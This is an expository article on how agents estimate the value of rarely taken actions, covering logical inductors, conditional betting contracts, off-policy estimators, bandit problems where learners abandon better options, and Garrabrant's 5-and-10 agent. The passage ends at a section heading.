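# Judging actions an agent rarely takes: off-policy evaluation and exploration in logical induction and related theories

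## Why an agent can stay wrong about what it never does

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well an action or a different policy would do. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, possibly at random. The problem arises whenever an agent, whether a person, a company or a computer program, learns from the results of its own choices, because those results concern only the actions it took. Statisticians and computer scientists study the problem for agents that choose partly at random and keep records. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and mathematics, has a harder version, in which the agent may also reason about its own behaviour. It may become confident that it will not take some action, and so end up with no data about that action and no prospect of getting any.

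David Manheim gives an example he recalls from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), a book on choice and ethics in a deterministic universe. A robot stands beside an empty street. It has never crossed a street, so it does not know whether it would get hit and has no reason to cross. This is Manheim's version; Tom Clark's 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, confirms only that Drescher approaches his theory of choice through an example about crossing the street safely. However the example is worded, the robot's low opinion of crossing keeps it on the pavement, where it gets no evidence that could change that opinion. If its opinion had been too high, it would have crossed, and the result would have corrected the mistake.

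People are rarely in quite this position. A pedestrian has watched others cross and knows roughly how cars behave, so they can judge a street that nobody has crossed before. This works as long as the world keeps to the regularities the pedestrian has learned. If diving into a sewer brought a large reward, sensible people would never find out, because none of them would try it. An agent that cannot assume such regularities has to take an action to learn what it does, and the result will sometimes be bad.

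### Actions, policies and expectations

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the usual setting as a loop. At each step, the agent takes one of the actions open to it, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the function that determines each action from everything that has happened so far. Utility, written U, is a number for how good the result is by the agent's standards.

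The conditional expectation of an action a is the utility the agent expects given that it takes a. If P stands for the agent's probabilities and A for the action it actually takes, then

E[U | A=a] = Σ u · P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a),

where the sum runs over the possible utilities u. The division matters later on. If the agent gives probability zero to taking a, the fraction has no value, and if the probability is tiny, small errors in the numerator become large errors in the result.

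An agent that cares about its future may have a reason to explore. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that spreads its belief over all computable environments and picks actions with high expected reward. Because AIXI counts future reward, it may explore in order to learn. But it does so only when it expects the benefit of learning to outweigh the loss. An agent that is nearly certain that crossing is fatal expects to learn very little from crossing and to lose a great deal.

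### What happened, what is likely, what would happen

Three questions about an action are easily confused: what happened when the agent took it, what is likely given that the agent takes it, and what would happen if the agent took it. The answer to the first is a record, which for the robot is blank. The answer to the second is the conditional expectation. The third calls for a counterfactual estimate, at least when the agent does not in fact take the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. Despite the name, the "if" part need not be false, so an agent that has not yet decided can sensibly ask the third question about every option.

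A record can mislead about the other two. Suppose the robot did cross twenty times, always at night when the street was quiet. Its excellent record would be a poor guide to crossing at noon.

Conditional and counterfactual probabilities differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause. People who see a therapist are more likely to suffer from anxiety than people who do not, so the probability of anxiety given a visit is high. Staying away for that reason would be foolish, because it would not cure the anxiety. Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action with the best conditional expectation, weighing each state of the world s by P(s | a) and so treating the action a as news about the world. Causal decision theory, its rival, weighs outcomes by how likely the action is to cause them. It replaces P(s | a) with a probability that shifts only in response to what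 a itself would change.

Newcomb's Problem is the standard case on which the two theories disagree. A clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoff is then $990,000 conditional on taking one box and $11,000 conditional on taking both. The causal theorist answers that the million is already either in the box or not, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case.

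The counterfactual answer may not be the causal one. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued that the relation an agent needs for choosing, which he called "would be-if", can hold between an action and things the action does not cause. For example, if the agent were to take only the closed box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there. Drescher mentioned the formal accounts of counterfactuals by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but he doubted that either was necessarily the right one for making choices, and he offered no formal theory of his own. So the counterfactual, unlike the conditional expectation, has no definition that everybody agrees on.

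In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. *Spurious Counterfactuals* applies this to an agent that goes left. For that agent, "if I went right, I would get −10" is true, and so is the same sentence with +10 in place of −10. An agent that treats the −10 sentence as information about going right has a reason to go left. In the 5-and-10 problem from decision theory, an agent can come to prefer a five-dollar note to a ten-dollar one in the same way.

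The conditional expectation also has the practical advantage that anyone can check it against the result when the agent takes the action. If the agent takes some other action, there is never a result to check the counterfactual estimate against.

### How a program can be unsure of its own output

All this assumes that an agent can have probabilities about what it will do. That seems odd for a deterministic program, since its code and input fix its output. Drescher replies, in a passage that Clark reproduces, that choosing is a kind of mechanical process in which the machine examines claims about what would be true if it took each action, and then selects an action. A predetermined result doesn't show that the machine didn't choose, just as it doesn't show that a motor didn't exert force.

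Drescher's talk pictures a simulated creature with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The creature works out that going left would mean a fall, and goes right. It never goes left, and the reasoning about going left is what ensures that it does not. (Had the creature been mistaken, with a safe path where it placed the cliff, the same reasoning would have kept it from finding out.)

An agent does not know the outcome of its reasoning until it finishes, although that outcome is already fixed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a known algorithm will output. One may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on an unseen coin toss, in which case only observation can remove the uncertainty. Or one may know the input but not yet have done the calculation, as when the algorithm computes the parity of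 the 87,653rd digit of π, in which case thinking is enough. An agent that is a program has the second kind of uncertainty about "This program outputs a", a logical sentence whose truth it has not yet worked out. It cannot find out first by running a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to run a copy too.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. It requires that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. If φ is any true statement of arithmetic, then 1+1=2 implies φ, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1+1=2. An agent that knows its own code and input must therefore give probability one to the action it will take and zero to every other. E[U | A=a] is then undefined for the actions it won't take, so the agent cannot compare its options. It needs probabilities that stay short of certainty until it has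 done the computation and are reasonable in the meantime.

### The logical inductor

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based a theory of such probabilities on a model of a stock market. Each sentence φ in a formal language has a share, worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, which is also the reasoner's probability for φ.

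A deductive process settles the sentences over time. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2 and so on, each containing the one before. A typical choice for D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. If the agent and its surroundings are both programs, then "the agent outputs a on day n" and "the agent wins on day n" are sentences of arithmetic, and the deductive process will eventually settle them.

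A trader is a strategy for betting against the prices. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can work out its plan for day n in time polynomial in n. The plan turns the prices up to and including that day into orders, for example to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ. The sizes of these orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

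A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profit at limited risk. More precisely, on each day n, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with D_n by the rules of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, minus what it paid, are bounded below but not above over all days. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

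Such prices exist. For any one trader, it is possible to find prices at which it would make no trade. Garrabrant and colleagues combine an endless list of traders into one, adding more of them each day, and keep setting prices this way for the combined trader.

The criterion forces the prices to become more accurate over time. Take a sequence of provable sentences, one for each day, that a simple program can write down. Suppose that infinitely often, the day's sentence is priced below 90 cents. A trader can buy a share when this happens, wait for the deductive process to settle it, make at least ten cents, and then buy the next. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and its profits have no limit. No logical inductor allows this, so the price must eventually stay above 90 cents, and the same holds for any other figure below a dollar. Where no efficient program could find a pattern, the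 prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n is about 10 cents for large n.

The scheme still works when a sentence refers to its own price. Suppose a program outputs "left" on day n if the market's price for "this program outputs left on day n" is below one half, and "right" otherwise. If the price stayed clearly below one half, the program would keep outputting "left" and a trader could get rich by buying "left". If it stayed clearly above, a trader could get rich by selling. The price therefore converges to one half, and the market can do no better than treat the program as a fair coin, even though the program is deterministic. Traders can't exploit the small deviations that remain, because their orders must vary continuously with the price and so can't switch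 abruptly when it crosses one half.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees have limitations. They hold only asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong for any finite number of days. The algorithm also wastes enormous computing resources, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It only makes forecasts, so building an agent requires adding a rule that turns forecasts into actions.

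### Betting on an outcome given an action

Such a rule needs conditional forecasts, which a trader can express with ordinary shares. Write a for the sentence "the agent takes action a today" and w for "the agent wins today". Let q be P(a and w) / P(a), the market's probability of winning given a. The trader buys one share of "a and w" and sells q shares of a. The purchase costs P(a and w) and the sale brings in q · P(a), which is the same amount, so the position costs nothing on the day. When the sentences settle, it pays as follows.

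| Result | Share of "a and w" | q shares of a, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a and wins | 1 | −q | 1 − q |
| The agent takes a and does not win | 0 | −q | −q |
| The agent does not take a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a conditional contract, in which the trader bets on an outcome given an action, and the bet is void if the agent does something else. In the last row both sentences are false, so the share the trader bought is worthless and the trader owes nothing on the shares it sold. The sale brought in as much as the purchase cost, so the trader breaks even.

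Suppose a share of "the robot crosses" trades at 2 cents and a share of "the robot crosses safely" trades at half a cent, so q is 0.25. A trader who thinks crossing is safer than this buys one share of "the robot crosses safely" for half a cent and sells a quarter of a share of "the robot crosses", also for half a cent. If the robot crosses safely, the trader makes 75 cents. If a car hits it, the trader loses 25 cents. If the robot doesn't cross, the trader breaks even.

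For utilities other than winning and losing, the trader buys a share that pays U if the agent takes a and nothing otherwise, and sells E[U | A=a] shares of a. The trader then nets U minus that expectation if the agent takes a, and zero if it does not. The test for exploitation still counts the possible loss against the trader until the deductive process settles what the agent did. Also, a logical inductor's prices become coherent only in the limit, so on any given day "a and w" may be priced slightly higher than a itself. The ratio of their prices then exceeds one and cannot be a probability.

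A void contract also pays nothing to a trader who was right. A trader who knows the street is empty can buy the contract on a safe crossing every day at 25 cents on the dollar and still earn nothing while the robot stays on the pavement. The exploitation test constrains prices through traders' profits and losses, and a conditional contract produces these only on days when the agent takes the action.

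### The basic decision rule

The simplest way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it take, on each day n, the action with the highest conditional expectation:

A_n = the action a for which E_n[U_n | A_n=a] is greatest.

Here E_n is the expectation implied by the day's prices, U_n is that day's utility, and any fixed order among the actions can break ties. This is the rule of evidential decision theory, with market prices in place of an ideal reasoner's probabilities. Logical uncertainty makes it possible for the program to read prices for sentences about its own output before producing that output. The fractions are defined only if every action's price stays above zero.

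Under this rule, the robot compares the price of the contract on a good result given waiting with the price of the contract on a good result given crossing. If the contract on waiting has the higher price, the robot waits. That contract then settles, and any error in its price costs some trader money, but the contract on crossing is void.

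## Estimating the value of a rarely taken action from data

Suppose the robot crosses now and then, at random and with a known probability, and records what happens. Estimating the value of crossing from that record is a standard problem in statistics. Its difficulty depends mostly on how small the probability is.

*Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) describes the problem in rounds. In each round, the agent observes a context x, such as the time of day, takes action a with probability μ(a|x), and receives a reward r, which represents utility here. The policy μ is called the behaviour policy. The aim is to use n such rounds to estimate the average reward of a different policy π, called the target policy. If the target policy is "always cross", its average reward is the value of crossing.

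Agarwal and Kakade call this a counterfactual question about the recorded rounds. The answer applies to future rounds only if the distribution of contexts and rewards stays the same.

### Dividing by the probability

Take an action that the agent picks with the same probability p in every round, and let v be its true average reward. The inverse-propensity estimator ("propensity" is the statistician's word for p) counts each reward from the action as r/p, counts every other round as zero, and averages over all n rounds:

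v̂ = (1/n) Σ r_i · 1(a_i = a) / p,

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if the agent took a in round i and 0 otherwise. If the robot crosses in one round out of a hundred, each crossing stands in for a hundred rounds.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to v if one repeated the whole data collection many times. In any single round, the agent takes a with probability p, and the term in the sum then averages v/p. Otherwise the term is zero. Its expected value is therefore

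p · (v/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = v.

Taking the action only with probability p multiplies its expected reward by p, and the estimator cancels this by dividing by p. Only this step needs p to be positive. If p is zero, v/p is undefined and every term in the sum is zero, whatever v is. The proof also assumes that the random choice of action is independent of how well the action would turn out in that round. Agarwal and Kakade trace the method back at least to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The same division can correct payments to forecasters for how rarely an agent takes the action they forecast.

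The price of removing the bias is variance. The square of the term averages p · E[r²]/p², or E[r²]/p, so

Var(v̂) = (E[r²]/p − v²) / n.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so v and E[r²] are both 0.5. For three values of p, the table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) of the estimate and of the plain average reward over rounds in which the agent took the action.

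| Probability of the action | Expected trials | Standard error, inverse-propensity | Standard error, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.44, if there is any trial |

In the last row, each rewarded trial adds 1 to the inverse-propensity estimate. The estimate is 0 about 61% of the time, 1 about 30% of the time, and 2 or more otherwise. It averages 0.5 but is always a whole number, so no single estimate is close to 0.5. Reducing its standard error to 0.05 would take two million rounds.

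The plain average does slightly better in this example because it divides by the number of times the agent actually took the action, while the inverse-propensity estimator in effect divides by the expected number, np. If the robot crosses 120 times instead of the expected 100, the inverse-propensity estimate is about 20% too high. The plain average avoids this error, but in the last row there is a 37% chance that the agent never takes the action, which leaves nothing to average.

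The weights become necessary when p varies with the context. Suppose the street is quiet in half the rounds and busy in the other half, and crossing succeeds 90% of the time on a quiet street and 10% on a busy one. Always crossing would succeed half the time. The robot crosses in 9% of quiet rounds and 1% of busy ones, so nine-tenths of its crossings are on quiet streets, and their plain average approaches 0.82 as data accumulates. If each success is instead divided by the probability of crossing in that context and the results are averaged over all rounds, the quiet rounds contribute 0.45 and the busy ones 0.05, which gives the correct 0.5. For a general target policy π, the estimator weights each reward by π(a_i|x_i)/μ(a_i|x_i). The behaviour policy μ must give positive probability to every action the target policy might take in each context.

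### Unknown and very small probabilities

Often nobody has recorded the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) estimates them from the records themselves, using data from an online advertising company. The method works even if the behaviour policy is deterministic on any given day. If a search engine shows one advertisement all of Monday and another all of Tuesday, to equally many visitors, the record is as good as one from a policy that tosses a coin for each visitor. This requires visitors on both days to come from the same distribution, and the choice of policy not to depend on the data used in the evaluation. So an agent that never randomises can still produce useful data if its policy changes for unrelated reasons.

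Errors in the estimated probability of an action distort its value estimate more when the action is rare. Suppose the reward is always 1, and the estimated probability is τ when the true one is τ + ε. The value estimate then averages (τ + ε)/τ, which is too high by ε/τ. Strehl and colleagues use this example to show that the dependence on 1/τ is unavoidable.

They also put a floor τ under the number they divide by, so that a few rounds with huge weights cannot dominate the result. For an action whose probability p is below τ, the estimate averages (p/τ) · v. With p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.01, the action from the table gets an average estimate of 0.005 instead of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.007, so the estimate is precise but wrong. When rewards can't be negative, the floor by itself can only make the estimate too low. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates for an agent like the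 robot, which never tests its low estimates.

### Models of the reward

We can avoid the division by fitting a model that predicts the reward from the context and the action, then averaging its predictions for the target policy's actions. A pedestrian does something similar when judging a new street by its width and traffic. This estimate has much lower variance because nothing is divided by a small number, but its accuracy depends on the model. Agarwal and Kakade point out that if the model is a straight line and the true relationship is a curve, the error may not shrink however many rounds there are.

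A poor model is least accurate for rare actions. Strehl and colleagues give the example of a record with a million rounds of one action and a hundred of another. A learning algorithm that must trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other will fit the common action well and the rare one poorly. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value may well pick the rare one because its prediction is too high.

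A doubly robust estimator combines a model with the inverse-propensity correction. If ṽ is the model's prediction for action a, each round contributes

ṽ + (r_i − ṽ) · 1(a_i = a) / p.

The second part has mean v − ṽ by the same cancellation as before, so the whole estimate has mean v however bad the model is. A better model makes the differences r_i − ṽ, which the estimator divides by p, smaller. The proof assumes the model is fixed in advance, so people usually fit it on one half of the record and evaluate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

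In the example from the table, the model can be the constant 0.5, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues mention in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* as a possible choice for rewards between 0 and 1. Here the constant equals the action's true expected reward, but at p = 0.0001 the standard error falls only from 0.7 to 0.5, because the reward is still a coin toss and the estimator still divides its randomness by p. The constant alone would have had no error. The doubly robust estimator gives up that accuracy to protect against a wrong model, though it would lose none if rewards were predictable. If the action always earned exactly 0.5, the correction would be zero in every round and the doubly robust estimate would be exact, while the inverse-propensity estimate would still have a standard error of 0.5.

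### Actions with no support

None of this helps if the behaviour policy never takes the action. If the robot never crosses, two worlds that differ only in the reward for crossing produce identical records, so no analysis of the records can distinguish them. Any estimate has to rely on an assumption that relates crossing to something the robot has done.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies this situation in systems such as film and music recommenders, whose catalogues are so large that the behaviour policy may give positive probability to only a small percentage of the items. The inverse-propensity estimator leaves out the unsupported actions, which amounts to giving each of them a reward of zero. Its bias is therefore minus the reward the target policy would have earned from them.

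A reward of zero is the worst possible if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best possible if they run from −1 to 0. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on the second scale, in which a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. The bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. If each of those earns −1, they account for −0.6 of its value, and the estimator counts only the remaining −0.1. The two policies then look equally good, even with infinite data.

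Sachdeva and colleagues compare several remedies. Forbidding unsupported actions removes the bias but also rules out the best action if it is unsupported. Another remedy is to fill in the missing rewards, either with predictions from a model fitted to the supported actions or with the lowest possible reward. A third, considering only policies that rarely take unsupported actions, did particularly well in their experiments.

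All of these except the fitted model steer the agent away from actions it has not tried. Sachdeva and colleagues justify the pessimistic choice by noting that operators tend to give zero probability to actions with poor rewards, to spare their users. That is reasonable if whoever set up the behaviour policy knew which actions were poor. The argument is circular for the robot, because the robot avoids crossing only on the basis of its own untested opinion.

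A more recent method, *DOLCE* (Tamano and Nojima, 2025), uses changes in context over time. In the paper's example, doctors give a drug only to patients with certain symptoms, so the record contains no treated patients without symptoms. But some of the patients who got the drug had no symptoms a month earlier, so the probability of treatment given only last month's context is positive. The method divides by that probability and adds a doubly robust correction.

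The estimate is unbiased under three assumptions. First, given the earlier context, the behaviour policy must have given positive probability to every action the target policy might take. Second, the earlier context must affect the choice of action only through the current context. Third, the reward model must be right about how rewards differ between current contexts for patients with the same history and treatment, though it may be wrong about the level of rewards. This includes the difference between treating a patient with symptoms and treating one without, which can't be learned from the record. Tamano and Nojima report large improvements over standard methods when many individuals lack support, but the improvement in any real case depends on whether the model gets those differences right.

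### From records to beliefs

An agent that uses a logical inductor works from prices instead of the statistician's recorded data. Its conditional estimate, P(a and w)/P(a), also divides by the probability of the action, so if P(a) = p and the numerator is wrong by d, the estimate is wrong by d/p.

Suppose the robot gives crossing a probability of 0.001, and the correct price for "the robot crosses safely" is 0.0005, so the correct conditional probability is 0.5. An error of 0.0005 in that price, or a twentieth of a cent on a one-dollar share, moves the ratio to 0 if the price is too low and to 1 if it is too high, so crossing looks either fatal or perfectly safe. An error in the price of "the robot crosses" also distorts the ratio, since doubling that price halves it.

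Rarity increases the error more when an action's value is estimated from beliefs than when it is estimated from records. If the action has probability p, the standard error of the inverse-propensity estimate grows roughly as 1/√p, and it shrinks as rounds accumulate because errors in separate rounds partly cancel. When the value is estimated as a ratio of prices, the effect of a fixed price error grows as 1/p, and nothing cancels it. A logical inductor's prices become more accurate with time, but if the action's probability falls towards zero as fast as the price errors do, the ratio need not become accurate.

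*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) proves a related result for reasoners with limited computing time. In its opening example, someone who can only do quick mental arithmetic sees the number 7614829 on a passing car's licence plate. They might note that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and put the probability that it is prime at about 22%, although it is in fact composite (271 × 28099). An optimal estimator is an efficient program that makes such guesses about questions drawn from some distribution. No other efficient program's mean squared error is lower by more than a small margin, which typically vanishes as the computing budget grows.

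Suppose that a condition L holds for a share p of the questions, and we want to estimate a quantity f on those questions only. One optimal estimator predicts whether L holds, and another predicts a quantity that equals f when L holds and zero otherwise. By Kosoy's theorem, dividing the second prediction by the first gives an optimal estimator for f on the questions where L holds, but with the margin multiplied by 1/p. The margin grows by at most a constant factor if p stays above some fixed level, but the guarantee becomes empty if p shrinks as fast as the original margin does.

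The theorem requires p to be positive, but the program's estimate of the denominator may still be zero for some questions. In that case, Kosoy has the program output M, a number at least as large as any value f can take. The proof would also work with any other number between −M and M. An agent that treated M as a real estimate would rate an action it considered impossible at least as highly as any other.

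The essay *Musings on Exploration* cites this theorem to argue that conditional estimates are worse for unlikely conditions in general, not only for events of probability zero. The theorem only gives a weaker guarantee for unlikely conditions, which does not prove that the estimates are worse, though the example of the twentieth of a cent shows that they can be. The theorem's p is also a share of questions, not an agent's confidence that it will take a particular action. The essay describes exploration steps as a way to keep at least a tiny probability on every action so that conditioning works. This ensures that the ratio is defined, but it can still be inaccurate.

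### Conditioning on probability zero

People disagree about whether the ratio should stay undefined when P(a) is exactly zero. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, acknowledges that some find allowing conditions of probability zero attractive or even compelling. After reviewing the pitfalls, he concludes that probabilities with such conditions are for the most part "more trouble than they are worth".

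Treating conditional expectations as basic is attractive because people can often say what they would expect if they did something they are certain they won't do. A conditional expectation that is a basic part of someone's beliefs, rather than shorthand for a ratio, could exist even where the ratio is undefined. Kosoy remarks that treating it as basic is more natural from a Bayesian point of view, although the theorem above still requires a positive probability.

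The rest of the agent's beliefs don't determine what the value should be. A conditional probability q must satisfy P(a and w) = q · P(a), and when both probabilities are zero, every q satisfies this equation.

When we condition on an event of probability zero by taking a limit, the answer can depend on which limit we take. Suppose a point picked at random on a globe lies on a particular line of longitude, which has probability zero. The probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator is one third if we approximate the line by a thin strip of constant width, but one half if we approximate it by a thin wedge between two neighbouring lines of longitude, because the wedge is widest at the equator.

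An agent faces the same ambiguity about an action whose probability shrinks to zero. The conditional value of crossing approaches its value at a typical moment if the robot crosses only after a very rare coin-toss result, but it approaches the value of crossing blind if the robot crosses only when its sensors fail. Someone who wants a value at probability zero has to choose between such limits, which adds an assumption much like the ones statisticians make about unsupported actions.

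Learning more can also make it harder for an agent to evaluate its actions. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a test in which the agent receives an accurate prior over its own behaviour, including occasional exploration. If the agent uses only that prior, it can evaluate its actions by conditioning. But if it also updates on the other information it receives, it can infer whether it is exploring this time. Some actions then have probability zero, and it is unclear how to compute their consequences.

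## Misjudgements that prevent their own correction

An agent that judges its own options influences how often it takes an action, because it does so less often when it thinks badly of that action. A statistician usually has no such influence over the agent in the records.

If an agent avoids an action because it underestimates the action's value, and it gets no evidence about the action while avoiding it, then the estimate stays too low and the agent keeps avoiding the action unless something else changes the estimate.

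If any one of them fails, the robot can correct its mistake. If someone pushes it across the street, it gets evidence about crossing despite its low estimate. If it can watch pedestrians, it gets evidence without crossing. If it can measure the speed of the cars and calculate that it has time to cross, it can raise its estimate without anybody crossing. None of this guarantees a correct estimate, since the push might land the robot in front of a car.

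### Bad luck at the start

Suppose an agent chooses every day between two options. It knows that one of them pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.7 on average, but the agent doesn't know this. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the success rate (the posterior mean) is

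(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The agent is greedy, so it takes the unknown option while this estimate is at least 0.5 and otherwise takes the option that pays 0.5 for certain.

The estimate is at least 0.5 exactly when s is at least f, so the agent gives up the first time failures outnumber successes. The lead s − f starts at zero, and each trial raises it by one with probability 0.7 or lowers it by one with probability 0.3. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with one dollar bets a dollar at a time until the money runs out, if it ever does. Let x be the probability that the lead ever falls to one below its present level. Either the next trial fails, or it succeeds and the lead must later fall by one twice, so

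x = 0.3 + 0.7x².

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. If x were 1, the lead would be certain to fall without limit, which is impossible because it rises by 0.4 per trial on average. So x is 3/7, and the agent abandons the better option forever with that probability, about 43%.

In 70% of these cases, the first trial fails and the agent never tries the option again. Its estimate is then 1/3, but it still assigns a one-in-four probability to the option being better than 0.5. Even if the prior is correct and success rates really are drawn uniformly, the greedy agent abandons about 39% of the options that are better than 0.5.

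An overestimate does far less damage. If the true success rate is 0.3, the lead is certain to fall below zero, after 2.5 trials on average. Each trial loses 0.2, so the total loss is about 0.5. Abandoning the option when its success rate is 0.7 loses 0.2 every day from then on.

Greedy choice fails in much more general settings. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who choose one after another between two products of unknown quality. Each customer can see all earlier reviews and cares only about their own purchase. Each product starts with N reviews. If every customer picks the product with the higher average rating, there is a positive probability that none ever picks the better one. When the two products are close in quality, this probability is at least of the order of 1/√N, so a hundred times as many initial reviews might reduce it only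 tenfold.

Banihashem and colleagues also consider customers who lean towards the upper or lower end of what the reviews make plausible. Pessimists do no better than customers who go by the average. Optimists do better, but the probability of failure stays positive as long as their optimism doesn't grow with the number of customers. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), each person makes a fixed number of choices in a row and may explore among them, but failures remain typical however large that number is.

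Greedy choice can still work well in some known cases, such as when customers differ enough in their circumstances and the reward depends on those circumstances in a simple linear way. Some customers then have their own reasons to pick the product that others avoid, and what they learn about it carries over to the others, so evidence about the product keeps coming in.

### Patient learners

The greedy agent ignores the fact that a trial today can improve its choices tomorrow. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that an agent that takes this into account may still never find the better option. He considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses from a finite list of prices. Economists call this a bandit problem because each price is like a slot machine with unknown odds. Even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn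 which price is best, and may settle on a worse one forever.

This also happens outside pricing. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* cites a 1992 proof by Banks and Sundaram that, for agents that discount future rewards at a constant rate, whenever the optimal policy picks an option, there is a positive probability that it will pick that option forever.

Suppose the agent choosing between the two options above values a reward tomorrow at 99% of the same reward today, and its first four trials of the unknown option all fail. Its estimate is now 1/6, so it expects a fifth trial to earn 0.5 − 1/6, or about 0.33, less than the known option. At best, that trial would reveal the exact success rate. Under the agent's beliefs, knowing the rate would improve its reward by an average of 1/384 a day, because there is only a small chance that the unknown option beats 0.5, and if it does, it probably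 does so by little. With discounting, all future days together count as much as 99 days at full value, so the benefit is at most 99/384, or about 0.26. This is less than the expected loss, so the agent stops. It never tries the option again, because nothing it sees afterwards changes its beliefs about it.

If the true success rate is 0.7, four failures in a row happen with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The patient agent therefore abandons the better option at least 0.8% of the time, compared with 43% for the greedy one. A more patient agent keeps trying for longer. At a discount factor of 0.999, the same argument shows only that seven initial failures are enough to make the agent stop, and seven in a row happen about 0.02% of the time. For any fixed discount factor below one, some run of failures is long enough to make the agent stop, because the possible benefit of another trial falls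 towards zero while the expected immediate loss approaches 0.5.

Stopping is rational because, after four failures, the agent puts the chance that the option's success rate is above 0.5 at 1 in 32, and the expected loss from another trial is greater than the expected benefit. The agent can foresee that its policy will sometimes abandon a better option, but to rule this out it would have to keep testing options in the much more common cases where they are worse. An optimal policy is best on average over the worlds the agent considers possible, so it can still make a permanent mistake in some of them.

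### The agent that outputs 5

An agent that uses a logical inductor can fall into the trap without an unlucky trial. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent that outputs either 5 or 10 every day and gets a utility of one tenth of its output. Outputting 5 is therefore worth 0.5, and outputting 10 is worth 1. The agent follows the basic decision rule, with ties going to 10:

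A_n = 5 if E_n[U_n | A_n=5] > E_n[U_n | A_n=10], and otherwise A_n = 10.

One would hope that the agent learns to output 10. Garrabrant shows that there is a logical inductor with which it settles on 5.

He builds this inductor in the usual way, by combining many traders, but gives most of the starting wealth to one of them, the enforcing trader. Every day, this trader spends its wealth on conditional contracts to keep the expected utility given 5 at about 0.5 and the expected utility given 10 at about 0. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and outputs 5.

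The table gives the enforcing trader's profit on each contract it sells, with the prices rounded to 0.5 and 0.

| Contract sold | The agent outputs 5 | The agent outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility given 5, at 0.5 | 0 | void |
| Utility given 10, at 0 | void | −1 |

The trader's bets on 5 are accurate, so nobody can make money by taking the other side. Its bets on 10 are as wrong as they could be, but the market cancels them because the agent outputs 5. In the table, the trader loses money only if the agent outputs 10, and the low price of the contract on 10 prevents that. The trader therefore ends the day with as much money as it started with and repeats the bets the next day. This assumes that the deductive process settles the agent's output and utility before the next day's trading, so that the trader gets its money back in time. If settling takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy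 on a sparser sequence of days.

A rival who knows that 10 pays 1 only breaks even, like the trader who knew that the street was empty. Such a rival also can't easily get rich on other questions and then overwhelm the enforcing trader. In the construction that Garrabrant and his colleagues published in 2016, the market sets prices so that all traders together can gain at most a small fixed amount over all time. So as long as the enforcing trader loses nothing, the others win money almost entirely from one another, and together they started with little.

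A logical inductor can price a conditional sentence almost exactly right and still get the corresponding conditional expectation completely wrong. "If the agent outputs 10, its utility is 1" is provable, so its price approaches a dollar. But in classical logic the sentence is also true whenever the agent outputs 5. If "the agent outputs 10" trades at a tenth of a cent, coherent prices put the conditional sentence at 99.9 cents or more, even if the market expects a utility of zero given 10. The expectation can be so far off because it divides the small remaining error in the sentence's price by a probability that is just as small. Garrabrant considers the spurious counterfactuals of agents that reason by proof to be another form of the same problem.

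### How much depends on the rich trader

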